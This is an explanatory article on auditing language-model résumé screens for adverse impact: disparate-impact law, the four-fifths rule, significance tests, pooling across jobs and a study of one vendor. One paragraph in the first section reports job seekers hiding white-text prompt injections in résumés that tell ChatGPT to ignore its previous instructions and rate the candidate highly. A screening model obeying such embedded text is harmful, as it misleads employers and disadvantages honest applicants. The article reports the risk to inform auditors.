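# Auditing Language-Model Résumé Screens for Adverse Impact and Job Validity

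## How a language model screens résumés and what an audit asks

A language-model screen is a step in hiring in which a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, scores, ranks, recommends or rejects job applicants based on their résumés. Employers use these screens because they receive more applications than recruiters can read. Goldman Sachs received 315,126 applications for its 2024 internships, according to the World Economic Forum's *Hiring with AI doesn't have to be so inhumane* (2025). Under US law, the screen is a selection procedure, as is a typing test or an interview, because an employer bases an employment decision on it. An employer may have to justify a selection procedure that excludes far more members of one race or sex than of another.

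In an audit, the employer or an outsider tests how a screen treats different groups of applicants and whether it picks people who can do the work. Psychologists and regulators worked out most of the methods decades ago for written employment tests.

### One application, step by step

Suppose a nurse applies for a job through a hospital's website. She uploads her résumé as a PDF, and a program called a parser turns it into text and sorts it into fields for name, past employers, dates, licences and skills. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) points out that few researchers have studied parsing as a separate step. But parsing errors carry through every later step, so if the parser drops her intensive-care certificate, none of those steps can give her credit for it.

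The screening software then assembles a prompt, the text that a language model receives as input. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) gives the wording of the prompt it used to test fourteen models from eight providers. The first message assigns the model the role of a hiring manager who must decide whether a candidate gets a phone interview, and requires a one-word answer, yes or no. The second contains the job posting and the candidate's profile. The posting listed only the firm, job title, location and date, so the model had to infer the duties from the title. Employers can supply much more. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), a research system for Japanese graduate hiring, adds sample résumés, a description of the persona the model should adopt and written criteria for a good résumé.

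A language model reads the résumé and the employer's instructions as one stream of text, so an applicant can add instructions of her own. The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times story, describes a British recruiter who found a line of white text at the bottom of a résumé instructing ChatGPT to ignore its previous instructions and call the candidate exceptionally well qualified. Greenhouse, a hiring platform, estimated that 1% of the résumés it reviewed in the first half of 2025 contained such a trick. The staffing firm ManpowerGroup detects hidden text in roughly 10% of the résumés it scans with AI. Some of that text is only a list of keywords, an older trick, but either kind can change a score for reasons unrelated to the job.

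Depending on the prompt, the model may return a yes or no, a number, or a choice between two candidates. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), Castleman, Shen and colleagues gave models two résumés at a time and let them abstain if neither candidate was better. They note that many working systems do not allow abstention, since the employer wants a definite top ten or top fifty. According to *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process* (2025), most résumé scorers output only a number or a ranked list.

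A model's score leads to rejections only once someone sets a cutoff. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained four million applications screened by the algorithms of one vendor, pymetrics. Its models scored each applicant between 0 and 1 and labeled those below 0.5 "do not recommend". On average, 41.8% of applications got that label. Some of the vendor's clients preferred a red, yellow and green display, or five tiers. The cutoff matters to an auditor because it determines the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants who pass. Moving it can create or remove a gap between groups' selection rates without any change to the model.

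A recruiter may or may not see the nurse's file. Bommasani and colleagues counted "do not recommend" as a rejection because the positions they studied drew an average of 2,404 applications each, too many for people to read. Recruiters do look further down the ranking in smaller pools. The paper cites earlier research in which recruiters shortlisted applicants from the bottom half between 18% and 31% of the time. In a Resume.org survey of nearly 1,400 US workers, reported by HR Dive in August 2025, only 26% of companies using AI in hiring required a person to oversee every rejection, while 35% rejected people on an AI recommendation at any stage and 39% did so only in the early stages. These figures come from employees' accounts, which nobody checked against hiring records.

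### Kinds of screen

Some employers use a general-purpose model with no further training for the job. A recruiter or a simple program gives it résumés and a prompt. How many employers do this is unknown. Castleman and colleagues hypothesize that the practice is common among government agencies and smaller companies, and they attribute the lack of statistics to business secrecy.

Other employers buy a product from a vendor, which may combine a language model with parsing, keyword rules and its own scoring formula. Buyers often cannot tell which component raised or lowered a given score. Vendors handle more applications than any single employer. Greenhouse handles about 300 million a year. The National Law Review's *The Federal Government Quietly Removed Its AI Hiring Guidance* (2026) reports that Workday, a maker of human-resources software, disclosed in court filings that employers had rejected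 1.1 billion applications using its software. The filings came in a lawsuit by Derek Mobley, who applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and alleges discrimination by race, age and disability.

Older screens learned from an employer's own staff. Pymetrics trained a separate model for each client to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random profiles in its database. It assessed applicants through online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed, but developers applied the same method to résumés. Amazon abandoned a hiring tool after discovering that it marked down résumés containing the word "women's".

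The employer chose the examples for the older kind of screen, so an auditor can ask whether those 50 people were good at the job or merely employed in it. A general-purpose model comes with no such sample. How it rates a nurse depends on its training text and the prompt. The developers of the most widely adopted models keep their code and data private, so the auditor is left to submit résumés and study the output.

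### How many employers use them

No survey measures language-model screening separately, so the best available figure is for AI in recruiting generally. *The State of AI in HR 2026*, from SHRM, a US association of human-resources professionals, found that 27% of organizations use AI in recruiting and 39% use it somewhere in their HR departments. SHRM ran the survey in December 2025 and gives its sample as 1,908 people in one place and 1,722 in another. SHRM's *2025 Talent Trends*, based on a February 2025 survey, found that 44% of organizations using AI in recruiting used it to screen résumés. If that share still held in December, combining the two surveys suggests that roughly 12% of organizations were screening résumés with AI, an unknown part of them with a language model. The February survey also put AI use in recruiting at 51%, which is hard to reconcile with 27% ten months later unless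 the 51% counts only organizations that already used AI in HR.

The 12% figure probably understates how often applicants meet these screens, because large employers receive far more applications and are more likely to use AI in HR. Among organizations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% use it, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100.

MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* (2026) reports much higher numbers from a March 2026 poll of 1,000 US human-resources employees. In the poll, 73% of employers said they used AI in hiring decisions, and 65% of hiring managers said AI rejected applicants automatically before any person looked. CPA Practice Advisor repeated these figures for accountants in *73% of Employers Say They Use AI in Hiring Decisions*. MyPerfectResume sells résumé help to job seekers, and "use AI in hiring decisions" could cover a manager asking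 a chatbot for interview questions. SHRM's breakdown by area of HR work is safer to rely on, though its panel is not a random sample of employers either.

The most repeated figure, that 90% of employers screen with AI, comes from a survey that did not measure AI use. *Hidden Workers* (Fuller, Raman and colleagues, 2021), a study by Harvard Business School and the consulting firm Accenture, surveyed 2,275 senior leaders in the United States, Britain and Germany in January and February 2020. More than 90% used recruiting software to initially filter or rank candidates, with 94% using it for middle-skill jobs and 92% for high-skill ones. The software included simple rules, such as rejecting anyone without a college degree or with a gap in employment, and the survey took place almost three years before ChatGPT appeared. In March 2025 a World Economic Forum article still described "some form of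 automated system". By October a New York Times story said "roughly 90% of employers" used AI to filter or rank résumés, and credited the World Economic Forum. Castleman and colleagues repeat the number but qualify it with "allegedly".

The same World Economic Forum article states that 88% of companies use AI for initial screening. Fuller and colleagues also report 88%, but as the share of employers who said their process screened out qualified high-skill candidates for not matching the exact job description. The article's figure may come from theirs, but that is a guess.

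### What the law forbids

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex and national origin, and other federal statutes cover age (from 40) and disability. A protected group is a set of people who share one of these traits.

The law recognises two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected trait, as when a recruiter instructs a model to prefer men. Disparate impact is the legal claim that a neutral practice disproportionately excludes a protected group without sufficient justification. For example, the hospital's screen might reject everyone with a two-year gap in employment. That rule doesn't mention sex or motherhood, but it may reject many more women than men, and the hospital may then have to defend it.

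*DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026, Courthouse News) outlines the three steps of a disparate-impact case. First, the applicant must show that a specific practice causes a significant statistical disparity between groups. The employer can respond by showing that the practice is job-related and serves a legitimate business need. The applicant can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, another selection method that would serve the employer equally well and exclude fewer members of the disadvantaged group.

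The Justice Department now disputes the older reading of the statute on how much proof each step requires. For the second step, the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978 set out what evidence can show that a procedure is job-related.

### Three questions for an audit

An auditor can ask whether changing the name on a résumé changes its result, whether groups pass at different rates, and whether scores predict or represent job performance. Each question needs its own data, and answering one does not answer the others.

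To test whether a name affects the outcome, the auditor runs a paired name test. She submits one résumé twice, changing only the name to one that readers associate with another race or sex, and compares the outcomes. A difference is evidence of disparate treatment, but she can conclude little about pass rates from finding no difference. The pymetrics models scored applicants on how they played games, so changing a name could not have changed a score. Bommasani and colleagues still found adverse impact against Black applicants, meaning a substantially lower selection rate, at 10.6% of the positions they could test. A perfect result in the name test also would not show that the games were related to the work.

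Comparing pass rates requires a real or realistic pool of applicants and a record of who passed. The comparison supplies the evidence for the first step of a disparate-impact case. Equal rates do not show that a screen selects capable workers. A hospital that drew its interview list by lottery would, over many applicants, pass every group at about the same rate without assessing anyone's nursing. Equal rates can also hide a penalty on names. If a screen takes five points off every résumé with a typically Black name, but the Black applicants for this job have stronger résumés, 40% of each group may pass, and the pass rates will not reveal the deduction.

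The remaining question is validity, the degree to which evidence supports using the scores to choose people for this job. Scores *predict* performance if people who score higher later do the work better, and a procedure *represents* performance if its tasks are a fair sample of the work. A telephone helpline for Spanish speakers might score résumés on fluency in Spanish. Those scores could predict performance very well, but Hispanic applicants would pass far more often than others, so the comparison of pass rates would show a large gap.

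Castleman and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 pairs of résumés in which one candidate had more of the qualifications in the job description, and the model picked that candidate 96% of the time. But when they forced it to choose between equally qualified candidates whose names or affiliations signalled race and sex, it still selected the groups at unequal rates. The 96% figure is based on qualifications that the researchers wrote into the résumés, and the experiment did not measure job performance.

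## Measuring adverse impact: the four-fifths rule and statistical significance

An auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who pass the screen. Suppose 250 of 500 White applicants and 105 of 300 Black applicants pass a hospital's screen for nursing jobs. Their selection rates are 50% and 35%. The impact ratio is the lower rate divided by the highest one, 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. Because this is less than 0.8, the gap is evidence of adverse impact against Black applicants under the four-fifths rule.

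The impact ratio is a group's pass rate divided by the highest pass rate of any group. If Asian applicants passed at 60%, White applicants at 50% and Black applicants at 42%, the ratio for Black applicants would be 42/60, or 0.70, which is below the four-fifths threshold. Dividing by the White rate would give 0.84, which is above it. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, criticize a formula common in research on algorithmic fairness because it always divides by the majority group's rate.

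### Where the rule comes from

According to *Shortcomings of the 80% Rule* (Thomas, 2009), a panel of 32 professionals drew up the four-fifths rule in 1971 for California's Fair Employment Practice Commission, which published it in October 1972. Federal agencies disagreed about employment tests, and by the end of 1976 they had two different sets of guidelines. In August 1978, the Civil Service Commission, the Departments of Labor and Justice, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, adopted a single set (EEOC, *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, 1978).

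The four-fifths rule is in section 4D of the Uniform Guidelines, in the Code of Federal Regulations (EEOC, 2024). Federal enforcement agencies "generally" regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, and generally do not regard a higher one that way. A smaller gap can still count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer discouraged members of a group from applying. A larger gap may not count if it comes from small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if a special recruiting drive brought in an unusual pool of candidates. If an employer has kept no records and employs fewer members of a group than the local labor market would suggest, the agencies may infer adverse impact.

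In March 1979, the agencies explained the arithmetic in the EEOC's *Questions & Answers* with an example in which 48 of 80 White applicants and 12 of 40 Black applicants were hired. The hiring rates were 60% and 30%, so the impact ratio was 0.50. The agencies described the rule as a practical way to keep enforcers' attention on serious discrepancies and said it was not a legal definition of discrimination.

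In May 2023 the EEOC applied the four-fifths rule to software in *Select Issues* (2023), a guidance document without legal force. It reused the example of 80 White and 40 Black applicants, who now take a personality test scored by an algorithm. The agency explained that an employer may be responsible for a tool it bought from a vendor. It also gave Asian women as an example of a group against which a tool could have an adverse impact, although in 1979 the agencies had seen no obligation to compare combinations of race and sex.

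In this guidance, the EEOC recommended the four-fifths rule for drawing an initial inference but warned that it might not accept compliance with the rule as proof that a procedure was lawful. It also advised employers to ask vendors whether they had relied on the rule or on a standard such as statistical significance, which courts often use. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Disparate Impact Blow Makes AI Bias Claims Even Tougher* is only partly right to describe the guidance as endorsing the rule.

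The EEOC took the document off its website in January 2025; Cullen (2025) reported the removal on January 27 in *EEOC Scrubs Info On LGBTQ Bias, AI, Diversity From Website*. *Gone but Not Forgotten*, a 2025 client note from the law firm Cooley, attributed the removal to President Trump's repeal of his predecessor's executive order on AI. The document was still missing when the National Law Review checked in March 2026. Title VII and the Uniform Guidelines were in force then, but Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has proposed to rescind "decades-old" hiring guidelines.

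### Testing whether chance explains the gap

The impact ratio measures how large a gap is. With a significance test, the auditor asks how easily chance alone could have produced it. The usual test for two selection rates is the pooled two-proportion z-test:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √( p (1 − p) (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate of both groups combined. The numerator is the observed gap between the selection rates, and the denominator is the standard error, the typical size of gap that chance would produce if every applicant had the same probability p of passing. So z is the gap measured in standard errors.

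In the hospital's case, 355 of 800 applicants passed, so p is 0.444. The standard error is √(0.444 × 0.556 × (1/500 + 1/300)), or 0.0363. Dividing the gap of 0.15 by 0.0363 gives a z of about 4.1. A screen that gave every applicant the same chance of passing would produce a gap this large less than once in 25,000 tries.

By convention, a result is statistically significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, because chance produces such a gap less than 5% of the time. Most federal courts use this threshold in disparate-impact cases, as the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, noted in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014). The Supreme Court was vaguer in a 1977 case about jury selection, writing that a difference of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random.

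A significant z does not show what caused the gap. The Black applicants might have had fewer of the required licences, for instance, which the employer could raise in defending the screen. The formula also assumes that the decisions are independent, which is false if the same person applies several times with the same résumé.

### When the two tests disagree

The ratio and the z-test agree in the hospital's case, but two more invented employers show how they can disagree. At a small clinic, 10 of 20 White applicants and 4 of 12 Black applicants pass. At a national retailer with 10,000 applicants in each group, 52% of White and 50% of Black applicants pass.

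| Employer | White pass rate | Black pass rate | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 50% (250 of 500) | 35% (105 of 300) | 0.70 | 4.1 |
| Clinic | 50% (10 of 20) | 33% (4 of 12) | 0.67 | 0.9 |
| Retailer | 52% (5,200 of 10,000) | 50% (5,000 of 10,000) | 0.96 | 2.8 |

The clinic fails the four-fifths rule but its gap is not statistically significant, while the retailer easily satisfies the rule but has a significant gap. The two tests disagree because z grows with the number of applicants and the impact ratio does not. At the same pass rates, the clinic's z would be 2.9 with ten times as many applicants, and the retailer's would be 0.9 with only 1,000 applicants in each group.

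If one more Black applicant at the clinic had passed instead of a White applicant, the rates would have been 45% and 42%, and the ratio would have been 0.93, above the four-fifths threshold. In 1979 the EEOC and its partner agencies considered a similar case, in which an employer hired 16 of 80 White applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants. The ratio is 0.75, but swapping a single hire would give Black applicants the higher rate. The agencies wrote that they would not assume adverse impact from numbers like these without other evidence, such as a lower rate that persisted over time. An auditor can also enlarge the sample by pooling several jobs, though pooling has its own difficulties.

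A z of 0.9 does not show that the clinic's screen is free of adverse impact either. If its true pass rates were 50% and 33%, a z-test with 20 and 12 applicants would detect that difference only about one time in seven.

The z-test is also an approximation, and it becomes unreliable when counts are small. The usual advice is to switch to Fisher's exact test if any of the four cells (passes and rejections in each group) would be expected to hold fewer than five people under equal treatment. Fisher's test avoids the approximation by holding the totals fixed and considering every way the passes could have been divided between the groups. At the clinic, 14 of 32 people passed. If those passes were distributed at random, Black applicants would get four or fewer 29% of the time. Adding the results that favor Black applicants and are at least as unlikely raises the figure to 47%, far above the 5%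 threshold for significance.

Those percentages are also the four-fifths rule's false-alarm rates. When 14 applicants pass at random in a pool like the clinic's, the impact ratio falls below 0.8 for Black applicants 29% of the time, and for one group or the other 47% of the time.

The choice of test matters when, for example, 7 of 12 White applicants and 1 of 8 Black applicants pass. The z-test gives 2.05, which is just significant, but Fisher's test gives a probability of 7%, which is not. Fisher's test is more trustworthy here because only 3.2 Black applicants would be expected to pass under equal treatment. The same problem can arise in a large pool if the outcome is rare. In the Boston case, 1,789 police officers and cadets took a drug test in 2003 and only nine tested positive. Watkins and colleagues note that courts accept both Fisher's test and the chi-squared test (whose statistic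 is the square of z) as reliable, and that a judge may have to choose between them when they conflict.

### Counting passes or counting rejections

Suppose 98% of White applicants and 96% of Black applicants pass a screen. The impact ratio is 0.98, close to perfect equality. But the screen rejects 4% of Black applicants, twice the 2% rate for White applicants.

The four-fifths rule compares only pass rates, so a screen cannot fail it if at least 80% of every group passes. An employer could reject 1% of White applicants and 15% of Black applicants and still have an impact ratio of 0.86. The z-test does not have this weakness, because comparing rejection rates instead of pass rates changes only the sign of z. With 1,000 applicants in each group, pass rates of 98% and 96% give a z of 2.6.

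In 1979, the EEOC and other agencies gave the example of a rule against hiring anyone with an arrest record, which disqualified 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic White people. The pass rates were 90% and 96%, a ratio of 0.94, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. The agencies wrote that they would still find adverse impact because the figures covered the whole country and Hispanic people were two and a half times as likely to be disqualified.

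The outcome of the Boston litigation also depended on whether to compare pass rates or failure rates. Between 1999 and 2006 the police department tested hair samples for cocaine and other drugs. Of 4,222 tests on Black officers and cadets, 55 were positive for cocaine, compared with 30 of 10,885 on White ones. Black officers and cadets passed 98.7% of the time and White ones 99.7%, but Black officers and cadets failed almost five times as often. The trial judge accepted the four-fifths rule and ruled for the city. According to the lawyers Califano and Kappelman (2012), he reasoned that looking at failure rates missed the point of a rule about selection. Their practical lesson for employers was that the same data may look more favorable from another perspective.

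The First Circuit vacated that ruling in 2014. It imagined a department with 500 Black and 1,200 White officers that fires 90 of the Black officers and none of the White ones. Since 82% of the Black officers keep their jobs, the department passes the four-fifths rule. Comparing firing rates instead of retention rates would flag this department, but the court pointed out that it would also flag one that fired a single Black officer and nobody else.

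### How the cutoff changes the ratio

The impact ratio can depend heavily on where the employer sets the cutoff, because the cutoff determines each group's selection rate. The table below shows invented scores for 1,000 White and 1,000 Black applicants. Scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, but the average for Black applicants is 0.3 standard deviations lower.

| White pass rate | Black pass rate | Impact ratio | Black rejection rate ÷ White rejection rate | z |
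|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 83.7% | 0.93 | 1.63 | 4.2 |
| 50% | 38.2% | 0.76 | 1.24 | 5.3 |
| 10% | 5.7% | 0.57 | 1.05 | 3.6 |

Every row uses the same model and applicants. The screen satisfies the four-fifths rule at a low cutoff but fails it badly at a high one. If we compare rejections instead, the gap looks largest at the low cutoff and nearly vanishes at the high one. All three gaps are statistically significant.

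The auditor should test the cutoff the employer actually uses. She takes the scores recorded when people applied, because a language model may score the same résumé differently on a second run. She marks each applicant as passed or rejected under the cutoff in force that day, then calculates the selection rates, the impact ratio and z.

Often there is no fixed cutoff. If a recruiter interviews the 50 highest scorers for each job, the cutoff changes from job to job, so the auditor should count who advanced. If the software sorts people into red, yellow and green, the auditor should test every boundary that changes what happens to an applicant. A vendor's ratio calculated at some other cutoff is not evidence about the employer's screen. New York City's audit rule has a standard substitute for the selection rate, the "scoring rate", which is the share of a group scoring above the overall median.

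Comparing average scores can miss adverse impact. If two groups have the same average but one group's scores are bunched more tightly around it, a smaller share of that group will clear a high cutoff.

In 1978 the EEOC and the other agencies that adopted the Uniform Guidelines wrote that ranking applicants was likely to have a greater adverse effect than using scores only to remove unqualified people. Under the Guidelines, an employer must justify a cutoff that causes adverse impact, and evidence that justifies a pass/fail screen may be too weak to justify ranking.

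### Objections to the rule, and the agencies' reply

Courts have been skeptical of the four-fifths rule for decades. The Supreme Court said in 1988 that it had provided no more than a rule of thumb, and the Third Circuit called it not "particularly persuasive" in 2010. In 1985 the First Circuit refused to let a plaintiff rely on the rule because the sample was small. In the Boston case, it refused to let the employer use the rule to defeat a statistically significant result from a large sample. Watkins and colleagues conclude that breaking the rule is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact.

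When the agencies invited comments on the draft Guidelines, some employers' representatives and some professionals asked for a test of statistical significance instead of the four-fifths rule. Some civil rights groups complained that the rule tolerated a certain amount of unlawful discrimination. The EEOC and the other agencies rejected both positions. They answered that most employers do not hire or promote enough people for any one job to rely mainly on significance tests. In 1979 they added that a significance test on a small sample is likely to miss even a large real difference, whereas anyone can work out whether one rate is four-fifths of another. The First Circuit accepted part of this reasoning, agreeing that the rule may help employers who do not want to do a fuller statistical analysis.

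Courts disagree about whether a statistically significant gap must also be large. The Guidelines require both for gaps smaller than one-fifth. The First Circuit saw the appeal of this requirement, since a coin that lands on tails 50.1% of the time in a million flips shows a significant but trivial bias. But it found no objective way to decide how large a gap must be, and held that a plaintiff need not prove that the gap is large. It reasoned that an employer with a small gap can still defend its practice as job-related, and that the plaintiff would then struggle to show that an alternative reduced an already small effect. In 1991, the Second Circuit had found no disparate impact where the gap was significant but "of limited magnitude". DCI Consulting's *Jones et. al. v. Boston Police Department*, a commentary by specialists in employment testing, treats the question as unsettled.

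The agencies' 1978 reply still holds for the clinic with 32 applicants, though the false-alarm figures suggest that a ratio below 0.8 there justifies little more than collecting more data. The reply holds less well for a large employer. The positions that Bommasani and colleagues studied drew, on average, more than enough applications for a significance test. At the retailer's scale, with 10,000 applicants in each group, even a gap of two percentage points is statistically significant, so the auditor needs the impact ratio and the rejection rates to judge whether the gap is large enough to matter.

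## Which decisions to count: one job, one step, and the recruiter who sees the score

An impact ratio depends on which decisions the auditor includes. Suppose an employer uses one screen for two jobs, and 100 White and 100 Black applicants apply for each. In job A, 40 White and 60 Black applicants pass. In job B, 60 White and 40 Black applicants pass. If the auditor pools the two jobs, 100 of the 200 applicants in each group pass, and the ratio is 1.0. If she calculates the ratio for each job separately, both ratios are 40/60, or 0.67, and both gaps are statistically significant (z = 2.8). Job A has adverse impact against White applicants, and job B has it against Black applicants.

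Pooling jobs can also create a gap that exists in neither job. Suppose a screen passes 80% of warehouse applicants and 20% of analyst applicants, with equal rates for Black and White applicants. If 80 White applicants apply to the warehouse and 20 apply to be analysts, while Black applicants do the reverse, then 68 White and 32 Black applicants pass overall. The pooled ratio of Black to White pass rates is 0.47, although the rates are equal within each job.

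An auditor with many small jobs may still need to combine them to have enough applicants for a test. The Mantel-Haenszel test does this without mixing the jobs. For each job, she subtracts the number of Black applicants who would have passed at that job's overall rate from the number who did pass. She then adds up the differences across jobs. The total is correctly zero for the warehouse and analyst jobs. It is also zero for jobs A and B, but only because ten more passes than expected in one job cancel ten fewer in the other, so she still has to look at each job.

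### What pooling hid at one vendor

The best field evidence on pooling comes from pymetrics, a vendor that scored applicants on how they played online games. Its models were not language models and did not read résumés, so their rate of adverse impact is no guide to a language-model screen's rate, but the problem of what to count is the same. Bommasani and colleagues analyzed 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people submitted to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

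With all employers pooled, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier reported similar pooled results. Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the 2026 paper, told the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) that buyers tend to take claims that a product has passed an audit at face value.

Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, leaving out those where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. They counted adverse impact only if a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

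| Group | Pooled pass rate | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

The 82 positions with adverse impact against Black applicants received 39,986 applications from them, a much larger share than 10.6%, because some positions drew far more applicants than others. If pymetrics had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the rate of the most successful group, 11,513 more of their applications would have gone forward.

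Applications and applicants are easy to confuse here. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the same researchers, states that 26% of Black applicants applied to positions with adverse impact against them. In the paper, 26% is the share of applications, while the share of Black applicants who applied to at least one such position is 30.7%.

Grouping by broad occupation also hid adverse impact in individual positions. In computer and mathematical jobs, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, yet 16.7% of those positions had adverse impact against them. Only architecture and engineering fell below the threshold, and that group had just eight testable positions for Black applicants.

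Splitting applicants by both race and sex showed more adverse impact. About 44% of applications from Black women and 35% of those from Black men went to positions with adverse impact against their own group. Part of the increase is arithmetic, because each racial group's rate is an average of its men's and women's rates. The highest rate among the smaller groups is therefore usually above the highest rate among the larger ones, which raises the denominator of every ratio.

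A test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time would flag about 39 of the 772 positions even if no model treated the groups differently. Bommasani and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results to 5%. It ranks the tests from smallest to largest p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. The limit for the p-value in place k is 0.05 × k/772, which is about 0.000065 for the first and 0.0065 for the hundredth. The procedure finds the last p-value in the ranking that is within its limit, then flags that result and every result ranked above it. Without the correction, 136 positions (17.6%) had adverse impact against Black applicants.

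A researcher estimating how common adverse impact is across a vendor's clients needs to correct for multiple tests, as does anyone who searches hundreds of jobs and reports the worst one. An employer auditing a single job runs only one test, so it can use the uncorrected result no matter how many other companies use the same vendor. Bommasani and colleagues argue that uncorrected results may matter just as much in law, because the EEOC may choose to investigate particular employers.

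The 82 positions may not all be violations of US law. Over half of the applicants have no country on record, and the most common city in the data is London, so some of these jobs were probably outside Title VII. The researchers also had no evidence on whether the games predicted job performance, and an employer could defend the gap by showing that they did.

It is not clear why the gaps appeared, since pymetrics tried to remove them while building each model. Outside researchers inspected seven models and confirmed this, in a study that the company paid for. Perhaps the applicants for a particular job differed from the sample on which pymetrics checked the model. If so, an auditor cannot rely on tests a vendor ran before the screen went into use.

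### Rejection by every employer

Someone who applies to several employers may be screened by the same vendor each time. Bommasani and colleagues call it systemic rejection when the vendor's models recommend against a person for every position she applied to. This happened to 10% of people who applied to four positions (about 3,600 people) and to 4% of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten (about 21 people).

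Some people would be rejected everywhere by chance even if employers decided separately. To estimate how many, the researchers calculated an independence baseline by multiplying the rejection rates of the positions each person applied to. If one position rejects 40% of applicants and another rejects 50%, the baseline for someone who applies to both is 20%. At pymetrics' average rejection rate of 41.8%, the baseline would be about 3% for four applications and 0.02% for ten. The researchers used each position's actual rate rather than this average, and the observed rates of rejection everywhere were still well above the baseline.

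Pymetrics reused people's results. An applicant could play the games only once every 330 days, and 12 of the 16 games were the same for every position, so one poor performance could affect her applications to several employers for most of a year. Pymetrics also used 42 of its models for positions at more than one company.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an experiment in which the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large US companies. The baseline predicted the rate of systemic rejection well in that experiment. For résumés sent to four positions, for example, it predicted 33% and the observed rate was 29%. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the excess at pymetrics may be a distinctive feature of screening by a single vendor.

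This comparison is weaker than it looks because real applicants differ in quality. Kline and his coauthors designed their fictional résumés to be equally appealing, so employers had little reason to keep rejecting the same one. A real applicant who reacts slowly or has trouble understanding the instructions might do badly with five different vendors, and the rejections would be correlated even though the employers shared no vendor. The excess over the baseline therefore combines the effect of sharing a vendor with the effect of differences between applicants. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that their lack of data on applicants' quality affects this finding, though not their finding of adverse impact.

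The researchers also asked whether rejected people could have succeeded elsewhere. At their request, pymetrics ran a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models. The 939 applicants with usable results each got at least 52 recommendations. Because nobody applies to 495 jobs, the researchers then restricted each person to models that shared at least one applicant with the models that person had actually faced. An applicant would then need 25 applications to bring the risk of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 under the independence baseline.

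Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that being rejected everywhere by one algorithm is worse than being rejected everywhere by many. They are responding to earlier theoretical work by some of the same researchers, not to the pymetrics data. Their main argument is that the number of jobs does not depend on how employers choose. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten end up without one whether or not the employers share an algorithm.

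They illustrate the point with three candidates and two firms, which take turns hiring one person each. If the firms share a ranking, candidate C misses out in the two of six possible rankings that put C last. If each firm has its own ranking, C misses out in 12 of the 36 combinations. The chance is one in three either way. The second firm can still hire C after the first firm rejects C, because the person the first firm hired is no longer competing.

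Hedden and Raghavan accept that sharing an algorithm could change which people miss out, and they consider whether it makes the exclusion of a whole racial group more likely. They conclude that this depends on the algorithms. If each available algorithm ranks some group at the very bottom, sharing one is certain to exclude a whole group, while using a mixture of them may not. If no algorithm is that extreme, sharing one cannot exclude a whole group, but using a mixture still could.

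The argument about the number of jobs seems right, and it weakens any claim that a shared vendor raises unemployment. It is a weaker answer to the pattern at pymetrics. Hedden and Raghavan think the same people are unlikely to lose out year after year, because a decent algorithm would respond to new credentials and recent work. Pymetrics scored games, and it kept those scores for 330 days whatever the applicant did in the meantime. A language-model screen reads new credentials, but it may judge an applicant in the same idiosyncratic way at every employer that uses it.

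The argument also does not affect the job-by-job figures, because each ratio compares groups of applicants for one position, regardless of the total number of jobs. An employer's auditor could not detect systemic rejection anyway, because she sees only that employer's applicants. No US employment standard requires anyone to look across companies.

### A fair total and an unfair step

Hiring usually takes several steps, so the auditor also has to decide whether to test each step or only the final result. The hospital's screen in the earlier example passes 250 of 500 White and 105 of 300 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.70. If the hospital then interviews everyone who passed and hires 25 White and 15 Black applicants, it hires 5% of each group's applicants, and the final ratio is 1.0. This raises the question of whether equal hiring rates excuse the disparity in the screen.

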